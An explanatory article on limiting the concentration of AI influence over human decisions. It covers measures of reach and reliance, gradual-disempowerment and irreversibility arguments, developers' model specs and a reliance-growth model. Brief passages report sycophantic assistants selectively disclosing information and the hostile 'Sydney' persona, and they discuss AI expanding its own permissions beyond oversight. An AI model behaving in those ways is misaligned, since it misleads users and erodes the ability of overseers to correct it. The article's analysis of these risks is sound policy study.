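# Limiting the Concentration of AI Influence over Human Decisions

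## What it means for AI to concentrate influence over decisions

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now advise people on purchases, symptoms, contracts and votes. They also draft letters and reports, and sort job applications, loan requests and benefit claims for the organisations that decide them. A decision is AI-mediated when a person or institution formally makes it but an AI system has supplied the options, facts, ranking, wording or recommendation. Influence is concentrated when one AI system or a few similar systems account for a large share of the influence on many people's decisions. Concern about this kind of influence is older than AI. German media law, for example, uses the term *Meinungsmacht* (opinion power) for one company's capacity to shape public opinion.

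The two kinds of system that matter most are language models and recommender systems. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, and an assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a product that lets users converse with a language model. A recommender system chooses and orders the posts, videos or goods that people see on a platform, usually before they ask for anything.

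### Influence as a difference

The influence of an AI system is the difference it makes to what a person or group believes, chooses or does, compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a thousand visitors book a room in a city. Without an AI assistant, 400 of them would pick a large hotel chain, but 550 do after asking one. The assistant has shifted a net 150 bookings to the chain. It may have changed more individual choices than that, since 200 visitors may have moved towards the chain and 50 away from it.

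The comparison depends on a baseline, which is rarely obvious. A visitor without ChatGPT might have rung a friend, bought a guidebook or opened Gemini. If Gemini would have recommended the same chain, ChatGPT by itself made no difference to that booking, although the two assistants together may have made a large difference. The definition of concentration therefore counts a few similar systems together. Agreement between systems seems to matter in groups too. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents pulled human participants towards a consensus the agents had created. The pull weakened when the agents were not aligned at the start or could not keep their expressions stable from round to round. A weaker model mostly affected the words people used and had less effect on the concepts behind them.

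Influence differs from formal authority. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) cites search engines, credit scoring and diagnostic imaging as cases where AI systems structure the available choices while humans keep the final say, and concludes that such systems function as decision-makers. The examples alone do not establish this, since a radiologist who reads the scan before looking at the software's output may seldom change a diagnosis because of it. A system can also have authority without influence. If librarians always approved loan renewals, a program that takes over the task and approves every request has authority over renewals but has not changed the outcomes.

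AI can influence decisions without having authority over them through agenda control, the power to determine which options reach the people who decide. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), regards this as the subtlest way for AI to erode human agency, because people cannot notice the absence of an option they never saw. He compares it with two more visible changes, in which AI replaces the human decision-makers or joins their group as a member.

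AI can influence people without manipulating them. An assistant that gives a correct bus time has influenced the person who then catches the bus. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes how the perceived authority of an AI prediction can alter people's decisions "without coercion, recommendation, or incentive change" while they still experience those decisions as their own.

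Some influence is plainly good, and a small model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) helps to count it. A person who is right with probability p_H gets advice from a system that is right with probability p_AI. When the person is wrong and the advice is right, the person takes it at a rate HR (the hit rate); when the person is right and the advice is wrong, the person takes it at a rate FAR (the false alarm rate). The accuracy of the two together is then

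p_H × p_AI + p_H × (1 − p_AI) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × HR.

Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time and a system does so 85 per cent of the time. The person switches to the system's answer in 60 per cent of cases where only the system is right (the hit rate) and 30 per cent of cases where only the person is right (the false alarm rate). The system then changes about 18.5 per cent of the person's answers. It corrects errors in roughly 15.3 per cent of all answers and replaces right answers with wrong ones in 3.2 per cent, so accuracy rises from 70 to about 82 per cent. Always following the system would have given 85 per cent, and following it only when it was right would have given 95.5. Some of this person's errors therefore come from too little AI influence. The case against concentration has to rest on a further claim, either that one system's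 errors and biases would affect a great many decisions at once or that whoever controls the system would gain a power nobody granted.

### Many people, one person, one institution

Concentration can arise across a population, within one person's life, or inside an institution.

One AI system can influence many people's decisions at once, even if none of them depends on it for anything important. If half the couples in a town ask the same assistant where to eat on Saturday, three restaurants may fill up. These similar choices need not be mistakes, since each couple may have a good dinner. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) examines why advice from an AI makes choices converge. The natural explanation is that advice carries information, which brings people with different starting beliefs closer to the right answer. On tasks that had a right answer, choices did converge more when the AI mentioned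 a number close to it. Sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to tell users what they would like to hear, works against this convergence because a sycophantic assistant discloses information selectively. In the paper's theoretical model, users who understand the slant can still infer the underlying information, but naive users converge less, so sharing an adviser need not lead people to the same choices.

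Over time, a person comes to rely more and more on one AI system. Someone asks an assistant to correct the spelling in an email, months later asks it to draft the reply, and later still asks it whether to accept the invitation. Reliance is the share of a person's behaviour that follows an AI's advice, and it can change with use. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models a case where the adviser's messages change it. OpenAI described the same trend as good news, writing in a July 2026 blog post quoted by CTV News that as "people gain confidence in the technology, they use it more deeply." Deeper use doesn't necessarily mean more reliance, because a person may ask more questions and discard more of the answers.

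Decisions inside an institution pass to AI while the organisation chart stays the same. For example, a letting agency buys software that scores prospective tenants. At first an employee reads every application and glances at the score, but a year later the employee reads only the ten applications with the highest scores. The shift begins before the software recommends anything, because the software has already defined what the decision is about. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes need becoming a predicted cost, merit a score and opportunity an eligibility threshold.

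AI could gain this influence without anyone intending it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI seeks power. According to the paper, these three systems have served human interests partly because they needed human labour and thought, and a firm that insists on close human oversight of its hiring, investments or choice of suppliers risks losing to one that does not. The paper granted that individual humans still guided most economic activity when it was written, so its argument is about a trend. RAND's Boudreaux similarly argues that each delegation to AI may be sensible, but thousands or millions of them may add up to a situation in which no human is really deciding anything.

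According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), it remains unclear which of their own consequential decisions the companies building the most capable models commit to leaving to humans. Anthropic, which develops the assistant Claude, is considering mandatory human review and approval of certain decisions as AI agents take over more of its research, but it has not named those decisions. Requiring human approval would solve only part of the problem, because employees add little by approving decisions they are unable to judge.

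### Who holds the influence

An assistant's influence over people belongs partly to the system itself, partly to its developer and partly to its deployer, the organisation that offers the system to users. The system influences people through habits of emphasis, wording and recommendation that it acquired in training, some of which nobody chose. The developer can set such habits on purpose by selecting the training data and the answers it rewards, or by writing a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words and that the user usually does not see. The deployer influences people through design. It decides how many options the screen shows, whether the recommendation appears before or after the person has formed a view, and how hard it is to refuse the recommendation. Many deployers also add their own system prompt.

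A bank's chatbot might keep recommending one credit card for several reasons. The model may have learned to favour the card because its name is common in the training text. The developer may have trained the model to favour a commercial partner. Or the bank may have instructed the chatbot to mention its own card first. The customer sees the same recommendation in each case, but a rule that binds the bank would correct only the last.

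OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT, and it also sells advertising. Comscore, an American audience-measurement company, found advertisements in 6 per cent of the hotel-related ChatGPT prompts it analysed in March 2026, 14 per cent in April and 24 per cent in May. An advertisement beside an answer means that another party has an interest in the decision when the user is choosing, though it does not prove that the answer changed.

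A provider's power also extends beyond the content of the answers. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) locates this power in data monopolies, restricted access to models and the authority to change the terms of service, and argues that disclosing how a model weighs its variables cannot resolve the problem. Even with that disclosure, the people affected still need to decide together whether to adopt a system, how far to use it and which decisions not to automate. In a small example of control over access, Google cut the models available to free Gemini accounts to one, Flash-Lite, in October 2026 and gave no reason in its help pages, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

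Kulveit and colleagues observe that debate often focuses on AI concentrating power in a small group of humans, and ask readers also to consider AI systems gaining power at the expense of humans in general. Removing a dominant company would address the first danger but might not reduce the second, if its successors trained similar models on similar data.

### Reach, market share and influence

Companies publish figures on reach, the share of people or decisions that a system touches. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), dated 29 September, counts 1.2 billion weekly users across the company's products. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, relaying a Bloomberg report on 3 December, puts ChatGPT alone above 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced on 28 October that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users,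 up from 650 million a year earlier. OpenAI's figure is weekly and Alphabet's is monthly, and a monthly total includes people who opened the app once. Recommender systems reach even more people. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Meta's apps, among them Facebook and Instagram, averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter. That total includes people who only send messages on WhatsApp. Muse, the AI agent Meta launched in August, had just over 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada.

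Economists have a standard way to turn shares of a market into a measure of concentration. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index adds up the squares of firms' market shares, so four assistants with shares of 50, 30, 10 and 10 per cent give 2,500 + 900 + 100 + 100 = 3,600. Squaring makes large firms count for more than their share. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* explains that the index approaches zero when many firms of similar size divide a market and reaches 10,000 when one firm has all of it. American agencies consider a market above 1,800 points highly concentrated, according to The Fashion Law's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, which cites the 2023 Merger Guidelines.

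The real market is close to the example. According to Comscore figures reported by Rijo, ChatGPT received 50 per cent of American prompts to seven assistants in June 2026, and Gemini received 30 per cent. The index was between 3,480 and 3,800, depending on how the other five assistants divided the remaining 20 per cent. In January, when ChatGPT had 70 per cent and Gemini 17, it was above 5,200. Concentration fell quickly but was still about twice the American threshold. Comscore did not disclose the size of its panels or its margins of error.

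The answer also depends on what one counts. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reported that ChatGPT had lost its majority in June. Yet by Comscore's count, about 69 per cent of the people who visited any assistant that month visited ChatGPT. Earlier in the year, OpenAI claimed that people spent four times as long on ChatGPT as on all its rivals combined, which would be 80 per cent of the time. ChatGPT would comply with a 60 per cent cap under the first measure but breach it under the other two.

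None of these units measures influence. Suppose there are two advisers, no one uses both, and everyone makes the same number of decisions. If 60 per cent of people use the first and follow its advice 10 per cent of the time, it steers 6 per cent of decisions. If 20 per cent use the second and follow its advice 80 per cent of the time, it steers 16 per cent. The first adviser then has three quarters of the users but only 27 per cent of the steered decisions. The index is similar in both cases, at 6,250 by users and about 6,030 by steered decisions, because it measures how unequal the shares are, regardless of which adviser has the larger one.

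Even the product of reach and reliance can overstate influence, since some people would have done what the adviser recommended anyway. If that is true of three quarters of the decisions that follow the less popular adviser, its share falls from 16 per cent to 4. In practice, it is hard to measure how many people would have made the same choice anyway. According to Comscore, about 25 per cent of credit card applicants saw Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, and roughly 5 per cent applied directly from pages where the summaries appeared. The share influenced could be smaller than 5 per cent, because some of those who applied directly had surely chosen a card already, or larger, because other applicants may have read a summary, changed their minds and applied elsewhere a week later.

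Trust in AI is also a poor measure of its influence. EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead* cites a survey in which 58 per cent of Americans who search with AI did so more often than a year before, but only 28 per cent of American online searchers trusted information from AI. People evidently consult sources they distrust, and may follow them when checking is too much trouble.

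RAND's Boudreaux would instead track how often humans override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI has authority over. These measures are closer to the decision itself, but they need to be considered together, because a manager who never overrides the software may be using excellent software or may have only forty seconds to decide each case.

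## Proposed limits and the reasons given for them

Proposals to limit AI influence restrict one of five things: how many people or decisions a system reaches, how closely people follow its advice, which decisions it may make, how it may try to influence its users, or how far one provider may dominate its rivals. A rule about one of these does not restrict the others. For example, a company that stays under a cap on users can still steer the users it has.

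### What each limit would restrict

Caps on reach come from media law, where some countries limit a single company's audience share. A regulator of assistants would set a maximum share of users, prompts or decisions and step in when a system exceeded it. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes a local variant, in which a community assesses the effects of an AI system before it is deployed there and may refuse it. A town that keeps a scoring system out of its schools reduces the system's reach, and no one has to calculate a national share. To use the veto, however, the town must know where the system is in use, which is easy for school software and nearly impossible for an assistant that residents open on their own phones.

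Limits such as reliance caps and memory resets come mostly from mathematical models of one person with one adviser. To enforce a reliance cap, someone must know what users did after the conversation, such as whether they took a job, sold shares or saw a doctor. The provider is best placed to find out, so a cap would give it a reason to collect more data about the people it is supposed to influence less.

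Most proposals concern which decisions AI may make. Liu and Xu (2025) sort these decisions by risk in *Human-controllable AI*. They would let AI act alone on routine work such as data entry, require human supervision for shopping suggestions and content moderation, and confine AI to a supporting role in surgery or the use of weapons. Assessing one decision at a time is a weakness when the concern is concentration, because millions of shopping suggestions can together shape what a country buys, even if each matters too little for a shop to pay someone to check it.

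Liu and Xu add that the human's choice must actually change the outcome. A regulator could test this by counting how often reviewers overrule the system and checking whether their rulings take effect. The broader idea behind the requirement, "meaningful human control", entered debates about autonomous weapons in 2013 and still has no universally accepted definition. Human participation thresholds avoid part of this problem by requiring a minimum number or share of people to agree, though they can't guarantee that those people have thought about the decision.

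Limits on pushing users toward a view apply to what a model does in conversation. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version of the company's published rules for its models, under which they should avoid "steering users with an agenda". Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) starts from what a model is able to do. It lists harmful manipulation, the ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale", among the capabilities for which the company assesses its most advanced models. Testing for this ability can't show how often a model uses it in conversations with millions of people. For that, an auditor would have to compare users' beliefs before and after conversations, or put the same question to the model many times and check whether its answers favour one side. A rule against steering with an "agenda" may also miss a model that favours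 a brand without anyone having intended it. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes a duty that would cover this case. Organisations that deploy AI would have a fiduciary duty, like that of company directors, to act in the interest of the people affected, whatever the source of the bias.

To limit dominance, *The Digital Gorilla* recommends that open-source, public and private AI development continue side by side, and that states build their own AI infrastructure so that they and their citizens do not depend entirely on companies. It draws on the American antitrust policy of the 1930s, which aimed both to make markets efficient and to stop private firms from acquiring state-like control over essential infrastructure. Dominance is the easiest of the five to measure, because there are records of market shares and of who owns computing power. But rivals reduce the concentration of influence only if their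 advice differs. A public assistant could give different advice from the commercial ones, although it would also give the government a new way to reach its citizens.

### How society could stop needing people

"Gradual Disempowerment", published by Kulveit and colleagues in January 2025, makes the broadest case for limits. People keep the economy, culture and the state serving their interests partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems' need for human labour and thought is a more important safeguard, and is easier to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

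The economic part of the argument is that AI could reduce people's influence over what companies make by reducing their wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American gross domestic product (GDP), and when the paper appeared, labour's share of GDP had stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Companies supply coffee because people have money to spend on it, and people have money mostly because companies need their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, wages shrink and people have less to spend. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on dividends or a basic income but have little influence over what the economy does. In the worse outcome, AI operations outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable even as total output rises.

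Kulveit and colleagues make an evolutionary argument about culture. Ideas have always needed human hosts, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That becomes less likely once AI systems can write, spread and select ideas. Their example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make Llama 3.1 405B, another company's model, behave like Sydney. They acknowledge that the harm was small. AI systems also played a smaller part in this example than the theory requires, since people spread Sydney because they found it fascinating.

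States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, all of whom can withhold their cooperation. A police officer may refuse an order, and an official may apply a harsh rule gently. Kulveit and colleagues note that rulers of states funded by oil revenue instead of taxes tend to answer less to their citizens. A government that taxed AI profits and automated its police would be in a similar position. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

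The comparison with oil is suggestive, but Norway has drawn large revenues from oil for decades and is still a democracy. Many countries also pay good pensions to people whose labour they no longer need. Institutions may outlive the conditions that produced them. The paper's answer is that the economy, culture and the state weaken one another's defences. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. If the state redistributes the money, citizens come to rely on a state that no longer needs their taxes and that they have less power to hold to account. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper does not estimate how strong it is or how fast it works.

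The remedies that restrict AI directly are mostly limits on decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI autonomy in particular domains, and restrict AI systems from owning assets or taking part in markets. They also suggest progressive taxes on AI revenue, to fund redistribution and subsidise human participation in key sectors, and cultural norms against AI that is too autonomous or not accountable enough. To check whether these measures work, they would track AI's share of GDP, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, the share of widely consumed content created by humans, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI. The spending figure could come from company accounts. The fraction of decisions would be harder to measure. If software shortlisted three suppliers and a manager picked one, for example,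 an investigator would have to judge which of them "primarily" made the choice.

According to the paper, limits on AI influence "will likely serve mostly as stopgaps" because of competition. Limits usually sacrifice something of value, and the more they sacrifice, the more a company gains by evading them. A shipping company that must have a person approve every route pays for the person and for the delay. As AI gets better at choosing routes, the rule costs the company more, and the temptation to let the person approve without looking grows. Countries face the same choice. If some give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose citizens have the least influence. Limits would therefore need international coordination, despite competitive pressures that grow over time.

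Of the five kinds of limit, this reasoning applies most strongly to those that make useful work slower or worse, such as compulsory approval of routine decisions. It is weaker for a rule that stops an assistant from favouring its owner's products. The owner loses revenue and will want to evade the rule, but a country that enforces it does not fall behind, because its citizens gain nothing from being steered. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but they regard limits as a possible step towards more robust measures, such as faster and more representative democratic procedures or AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. Such delegates would increase the number of decisions that AI mediates, so people would need some assurance about whom the delegates serve.

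### AI as a fourth actor

*The Digital Gorilla* maps who gains the power that Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing. It treats some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. A system counts as an actor when others must arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions that call for a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. This doesn't imply that the system is conscious or has rights, just as treating a company as an actor doesn't imply that it has a mind.

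Each of the four actors may hold five kinds of power. Economic power allocates resources, and physical power controls movement and force. Epistemic power determines what counts as fact, while narrative power shapes how people interpret the facts. Authoritative power depends on people accepting commands as legitimate. According to the paper, AI's power is now mainly epistemic and narrative, but epistemic power spreads into the other kinds, for instance when officials rely on AI to select the evidence for a policy.

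The paper uses this map to derive a constitutional approach in which each actor can check the others. Besides the local veto and public AI, it suggests barring AI from decisions that need human judgment, such as criminal sentencing and asylum; guaranteeing a human override where stakes are high; and setting up oversight bodies that can demand documents. It also proposes sunset clauses, under which an AI system's authority to decide lapses unless renewed. For benefits software, for example, this would shift the burden of proof from claimants, who at present have to show why the software should go, to the agency, which would have to justify keeping it every few years.

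The test for actorhood is too loose for a regulator to use in deciding which systems to include. A traffic light passes it because drivers plan around it, treat red as a decision and cannot override it. The paper lists further qualities of AI actors that would exclude the traffic light, including opacity and the ability to combine information from many sources, but it sets no threshold for any of them.

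*The Digital Gorilla* treats AI as an actor, but its cases support this view unevenly. When the British government cancelled school examinations in 2020, it used an algorithm to assign grades, then abandoned it after a public outcry. The paper presents this as proof that AI has a fragile kind of legitimacy, but the episode also shows that people could override the system, which makes it less of an actor by the paper's own test. A case from the British welfare department supports the view better. Its software wrongly flagged around 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud, claimants had no meaningful way to contest the result because staff relied on the same opaque output, and the department paused only parts of the system.

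*The Digital Gorilla* suggests continuously monitoring indices of market concentration, rates of startup formation, the geographic spread of computing power and surveys of public trust. Governments could collect all of these now. The paper also calls for governments to intervene when asymmetries of epistemic power exceed "defined levels", but it doesn't define those levels or a unit for measuring them. A regulator could therefore use the framework to decide what to monitor, but not yet to decide when to intervene.

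Calling a system an actor also risks hiding the company behind it. When a lender's model refuses a loan, the lender has chosen the model, set the cut-off and decided whether to hear appeals. The paper does not settle who is accountable for harm and leaves that question to future work. Until someone settles it, a limit on "the AI" has to bind a developer or a deployer in practice, because only they can pay a fine or change the software.

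### Lines around irreversible decisions

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, start from the premise that a society can survive many errors if it can undo them. They propose that AI systems should have no authority to carry out irreversible decisions, no direct control of critical resources such as weapons, energy controls or capital accounts, and no power to expand their own permissions or capacity faster than a small rate fixed by outsiders. This approach is appealing because it does not require anyone to prove that an AI system is always right.

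The argument rests on a quantity that Shu and Wei call decision-energy density. For any person, institution or AI system it is

E = λ × ι × ρ,

where λ is the number of decisions made in a given time, ι is their average impact and ρ is the number of places where each one takes effect. Multiplying E by φ, the fraction of those decisions that take effect without any real chance of outside reversal, gives the "control mass". Whoever has the largest control mass is the effective centre of control.

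This is hard to measure because impact has no fixed unit, and the choice of unit determines who counts as being in control. Suppose a shop's ranking system makes a million decisions an hour, each worth one cent and each reaching one shopper, while a loan committee makes two decisions an hour worth 50,000 dollars each. Measured in money, the ranking system scores 10,000 dollars and the committee 100,000. Now suppose each ranking takes six seconds of a shopper's attention and each loan decision takes an hour of a borrower's. Measured in attention, the ranking system scores 100,000 minutes and the committee 120.

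Shu and Wei anticipate the objection that "energy" is only a metaphor. They reply that economists use concepts such as market power that don't refer to a physical quantity. The comparison is weaker than it might be because economists can estimate market power, for instance from the gap between a company's prices and its costs.

The formula also treats advice strangely, because an assistant that can only recommend has a φ of zero, and so no control mass, even if every user does whatever it recommends. Shu and Wei warn that people who approve machine proposals under time pressure have not really kept control. But for φ to reflect what reviewers actually do, an investigator still has to measure reliance.

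The proposed definition of an irreversible decision has a similar gap. It covers any decision with a "large" expected cost of reversal, such as the use of force, binding court judgments, the shutdown of critical infrastructure and the release of self-spreading computer code. Few would dispute these examples, but most of the influence that worries people is over choices that are easy to reverse one at a time. If many employers use the same software and reject 100,000 applicants over five years because of it, reconsidering all of them would be hard, even though an employer could easily reconsider any one.

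Shu and Wei do have an argument about accumulation. If each action has a probability p of contributing to an irreversible loss, and the actions fail independently of one another, the chance of at least one such loss in N actions is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each action has a one in 10,000 risk of error, the chance of at least one error is about 9.5 per cent over 1,000 actions and about 63 per cent over 10,000, so a low error rate does not guarantee safety at high volume. The same is true of human clerks with the same error rate, so the formula is an argument against AI only because AI makes it practical to take many more actions. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which is a poor assumption for copies of one model because they tend to fail on the same cases. Shared failures make it less likely that anything goes wrong on a given day, but when they occur, they affect many places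 at once.

According to the paper's main theorem, the three boundaries ensure that humans keep the largest control mass. The proof is intended to show that the boundaries cap the AI system's control mass, but it doesn't establish that this cap is below the human level. Limiting the speed of self-expansion also doesn't limit its final extent, since even slow growth can become very large over time. The boundaries may still be sensible policy, but the mathematics restates the case for them without strengthening it.

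Shu and Wei are more persuasive on how boundaries gradually weaken. An organisation first automates recommendations, then low-risk actions, then gives the system more tools and lets it handle exceptions. Each step visibly saves money, but the loss of control is spread too thinly for any one manager to notice. Shu and Wei propose to test this by counting how many software deployments or repairs AI tools initiate and how often humans override them. Companies could do this from their own logs, but the paper reports no such data.

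### The rules developers write for themselves

The companies that train the most widely used models have also written their own rules. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a revision that organises its guidance around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the others are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This value is the closest of the five to a limit on reliance, but it does not specify how much reliance is too much.

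The Spec also contains a chain of command. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, businesses that build on its models give instructions within them, and users give instructions within both. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the revision, explains why models should follow this chain instead of judging what would benefit society. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of the social good, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good argument against a moralising assistant, but it is less reassuring about the company, which still sets the boundaries everyone else must work within.

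The newest documents give human control higher priority. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), from 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI's October revision of its Model Spec added two principles, one on cooperating when humans monitor, correct or stop a model and one on how models should use their memory of past conversations. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes a 37-page document centred on human control that is meant to guide the company's models from 2027. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and task completion, so a model should fail at a task rather than work around the rules. In an interview covered by Deccan Chronicle's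 *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called the code a constitution of sorts for future models. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, notes that it covers only the models Microsoft builds in-house, not every model a Microsoft customer might use.

凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) likens OpenAI's revision to Anthropic's existing constitution for Claude, since both companies use written principles to guide their models and make the values behind them more visible. Anthropic's January 2026 version of the constitution, like Microsoft's draft, gives very high priority to not undermining human oversight. Its guidance on user autonomy comes closer than its counterparts to addressing the concentration of influence. Anthropic asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, reasoning that a system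 that talks with so many people could affect society far more than an individual who did the same.

"Human control" can mean control by different people. A user may want to stop an assistant from mentioning a sponsor, and an employee of the developer may want to retrain it, but the user has the least authority in OpenAI's chain of command. A model that obeyed its developer perfectly would remove the danger of AI acting on its own, but it would leave the developer's influence over users intact or even increase it. Rules on oversight and rules on user autonomy therefore protect against different things, and a company can strengthen its oversight rules without changing its rules on user autonomy.

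Each developer also writes its rules, trains its models to follow them and decides whether they have done so. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网, citing Reuters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the revision "philosophically and practically similar" to its predecessor, which he thought a solid document. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't show models or readers what to do in hard cases, where a rule about autonomy is needed. For example, an assistant doesn't respect a tired user's agency by declining to pick a restaurant, but it might erode that agency by picking every restaurant for ten years.

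All three companies' rules govern how a model behaves in each conversation, and none of the rules described here caps the number of people a model may advise. A model could follow these rules and still lead ten million travellers to the same hotel by giving each of them the honest recommendation they asked for.

### If the advice is good, why limit it?

Those travellers might reasonably object to any limit, because they got a good room. The welfare case against limits generalises their objection. It holds that advice matters for its effect on people's lives, so if advice improves their decisions, limiting it makes them worse off. The person in the earlier example answers 70 per cent of questions correctly alone and about 82 per cent with an AI adviser. If a rule allowed advice on only half of 1,000 questions, that person would get about 760 right instead of about 820. Supporters of the rule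 would have to justify the 60 extra mistakes, which would be hard if the questions concerned drug doses.

A limit would also harm some people more than others. When an assistant becomes less available, a person with a family lawyer and a doctor among her friends loses little, but someone who has neither may lose the only competent advice within reach. And since people choose to consult assistants, a limit meant to defend their autonomy would override their judgment about how to run their own lives.

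The welfare view still supports a limit that prevents more harm than it causes. A limit may do so where a shared model makes the same error everywhere, where the advice serves an advertiser, or where a mistake cannot be undone. Under this view, those who want the limit bear the burden of proof and must provide evidence of harm.

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) gives the main reply that doesn't depend on such evidence. Pettit understands freedom as non-domination. One agent dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, meaning without being forced to take account of the other's interests. On this view, power over someone can be objectionable even when nobody uses it. The classic example is a slave with a kindly master. The master may never give a cruel order, but Pettit concludes that the slave is unfree because he lives as he pleases only with the master's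 permission.

A company whose assistant gives excellent financial advice to 50 million people could at any time rewrite the assistant's standing instructions to favour a fund in which the company holds a stake. If the company doesn't do this, nobody has lost anything by the welfare measure, but on Pettit's view the users already have a complaint because they depend on the company's goodwill.

Critics of Pettit, among them Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, respond that an unused power reduces freedom only to the extent that its holder is likely to use it. If they are right, the complaint is weaker when abuse is less likely, and the argument again depends partly on evidence about that likelihood. Customers, unlike slaves, can also leave. The more easily users can change assistants, the weaker the charge of domination, and ChatGPT's falling share of American prompts in the first half of 2026 suggests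 that many people can change. A job applicant is in a worse position because she can't choose which software screens her, and if every large employer in her field uses the same product, she can't avoid it by applying to another one.

Pettit also holds that only an agent can dominate, not a system or network. If a model favors one hotel chain and nobody chose or controls that preference, it may be harmful but is not domination in his sense. *The Digital Gorilla* cites Pettit in support of an order in which no actor dominates, but leaves open whether AI systems are agents in more than a functional way. Without an answer, the non-domination argument applies to developers and deployers, and to AI systems only as their instruments.

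The argument also supports different limits from those its supporters sometimes propose. Suppose a regulator breaks up a provider with 90 million users into three companies with 30 million each. If users cannot easily move, every one of them still faces a company that can alter its advice at will. Caps on reach do reduce the number of people any one company could mislead at once, but this good reason for having them is mostly about welfare. To reduce domination, a limit must check the power itself, for example through a duty to announce changes in the assistant's instructions, a right to contest an automated decision, or a practical way to leave. An advantage of these checks over all the caps is that an inspector can establish whether a company gives notice of changes, or whether users can take their history to a rival, without estimating what anyone would have decided without the AI.

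## A mathematical model of one person and one AI adviser

The case for reliance caps and memory resets rests largely on a model that Oberman published in August 2026. The model concerns an AI system that can only talk. Some AI safety researchers have proposed limiting powerful systems to talking, arguing that a person is always free to ignore what a system tells them. Oberman accepts that a person can ignore any single answer, but argues that the danger may build up over hundreds of answers if following them becomes a habit.

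The paper's example is a driver who starts asking an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking. A year later she follows its directions turn by turn and could not work out the route alone. She still wants to reach the same places, and nobody took a decision away from her.

### How reliance grows

The model divides the relationship into rounds, each with one message and one action. With probability ε (epsilon) the person does what the message recommends, and otherwise they do what they would have done anyway. So ε is the person's reliance, and at 0.2 they follow the advice in one round out of five. It changes from round to round according to

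ε(t+1) = (1 − δ) ε(t) + η (1 − ε(t)).

Here δ (delta) is the fraction of existing reliance that fades each round, and η (eta) is the fraction of the person's remaining independence that a message turns into reliance.

Suppose η is 0.01 in every round and reliance does not fade. A person who starts with no reliance reaches 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, after 100 rounds and keeps approaching 100 per cent. If 1 per cent of reliance also fades in each round (δ = 0.01), the figure after 100 rounds is 43 per cent, and reliance levels off at η/(η + δ), or 50 per cent, instead of approaching 100. Oberman does not estimate either rate from data.

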